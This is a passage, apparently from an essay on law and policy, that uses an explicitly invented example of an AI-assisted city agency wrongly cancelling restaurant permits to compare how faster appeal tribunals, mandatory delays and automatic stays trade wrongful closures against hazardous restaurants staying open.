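### A thousand permits in a day

An example with invented numbers can compare the effects of better tools and delay. A city agency uses AI to review the permits of small restaurants and cancels 1,000 of them in one day. It is right about 900, which have real fire hazards, and wrong about 100. On the same day, 300 owners appeal, including all 100 whose permits were wrongly cancelled. The agency has 14 days to reply, and AI can't shorten this step. A tribunal then decides ten appeals a day, or 20 if it uses AI. It works every day, takes the appeals in random order and decides them all correctly.

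With the old tools and no delay, the tribunal finishes on day 44, and the wrongly closed restaurants lose an average of 29.5 days each. The table compares these results with those under three reforms. The mandatory delay lets every restaurant stay open for 30 days before its cancellation takes effect.

| Rules | Total days that safe restaurants spend closed | Total days that hazardous restaurants stay open |
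| --- | --- | --- |
| No reform | 2,950 | 0 |
| Better tools only | 2,200 | 0 |
| 30-day delay only | 350 | 27,000 |
| Both | 0 | 27,000 |

Doubling the tribunal's speed reduces wrongful closures by only a quarter, mostly because the agency still has 14 days to reply. Delaying cancellations without speeding up the tribunal prevents almost nine-tenths of them. With both changes, the tribunal decides every appeal by day 29, before any cancellation takes effect.

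The last column shows why a city might still reject the delay. Letting 900 restaurants with fire hazards stay open for a month could kill people. If the agency had cancelled the permits over missing forms, the same 27,000 days would hardly matter. A court could reverse all 1,000 cancellations at once, but that would also keep the hazardous restaurants open. Caputo warns that courts should be careful about setting aside thousands of AI-assisted decisions together when many of them may be correct.

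An automatic stay, which delays only the cancellations that owners contest, seems a better compromise unless it leads many more owners to appeal. With the faster tribunal, no safe restaurant closes, and the 200 hazardous ones whose owners appealed stay open for an average of 22 days, or 4,400 days in total. But owners would soon notice that appealing keeps a restaurant open, and a chatbot can write an appeal in a minute. If all 1,000 appealed, the tribunal would need until day 64 to decide the cases, and hazardous restaurants would stay open for a combined 35,550 days, more than under the fixed delay. The city could let inspectors close the most dangerous kitchens immediately and charge a fee for baseless appeals, though the fee might also deter some owners with a good case.
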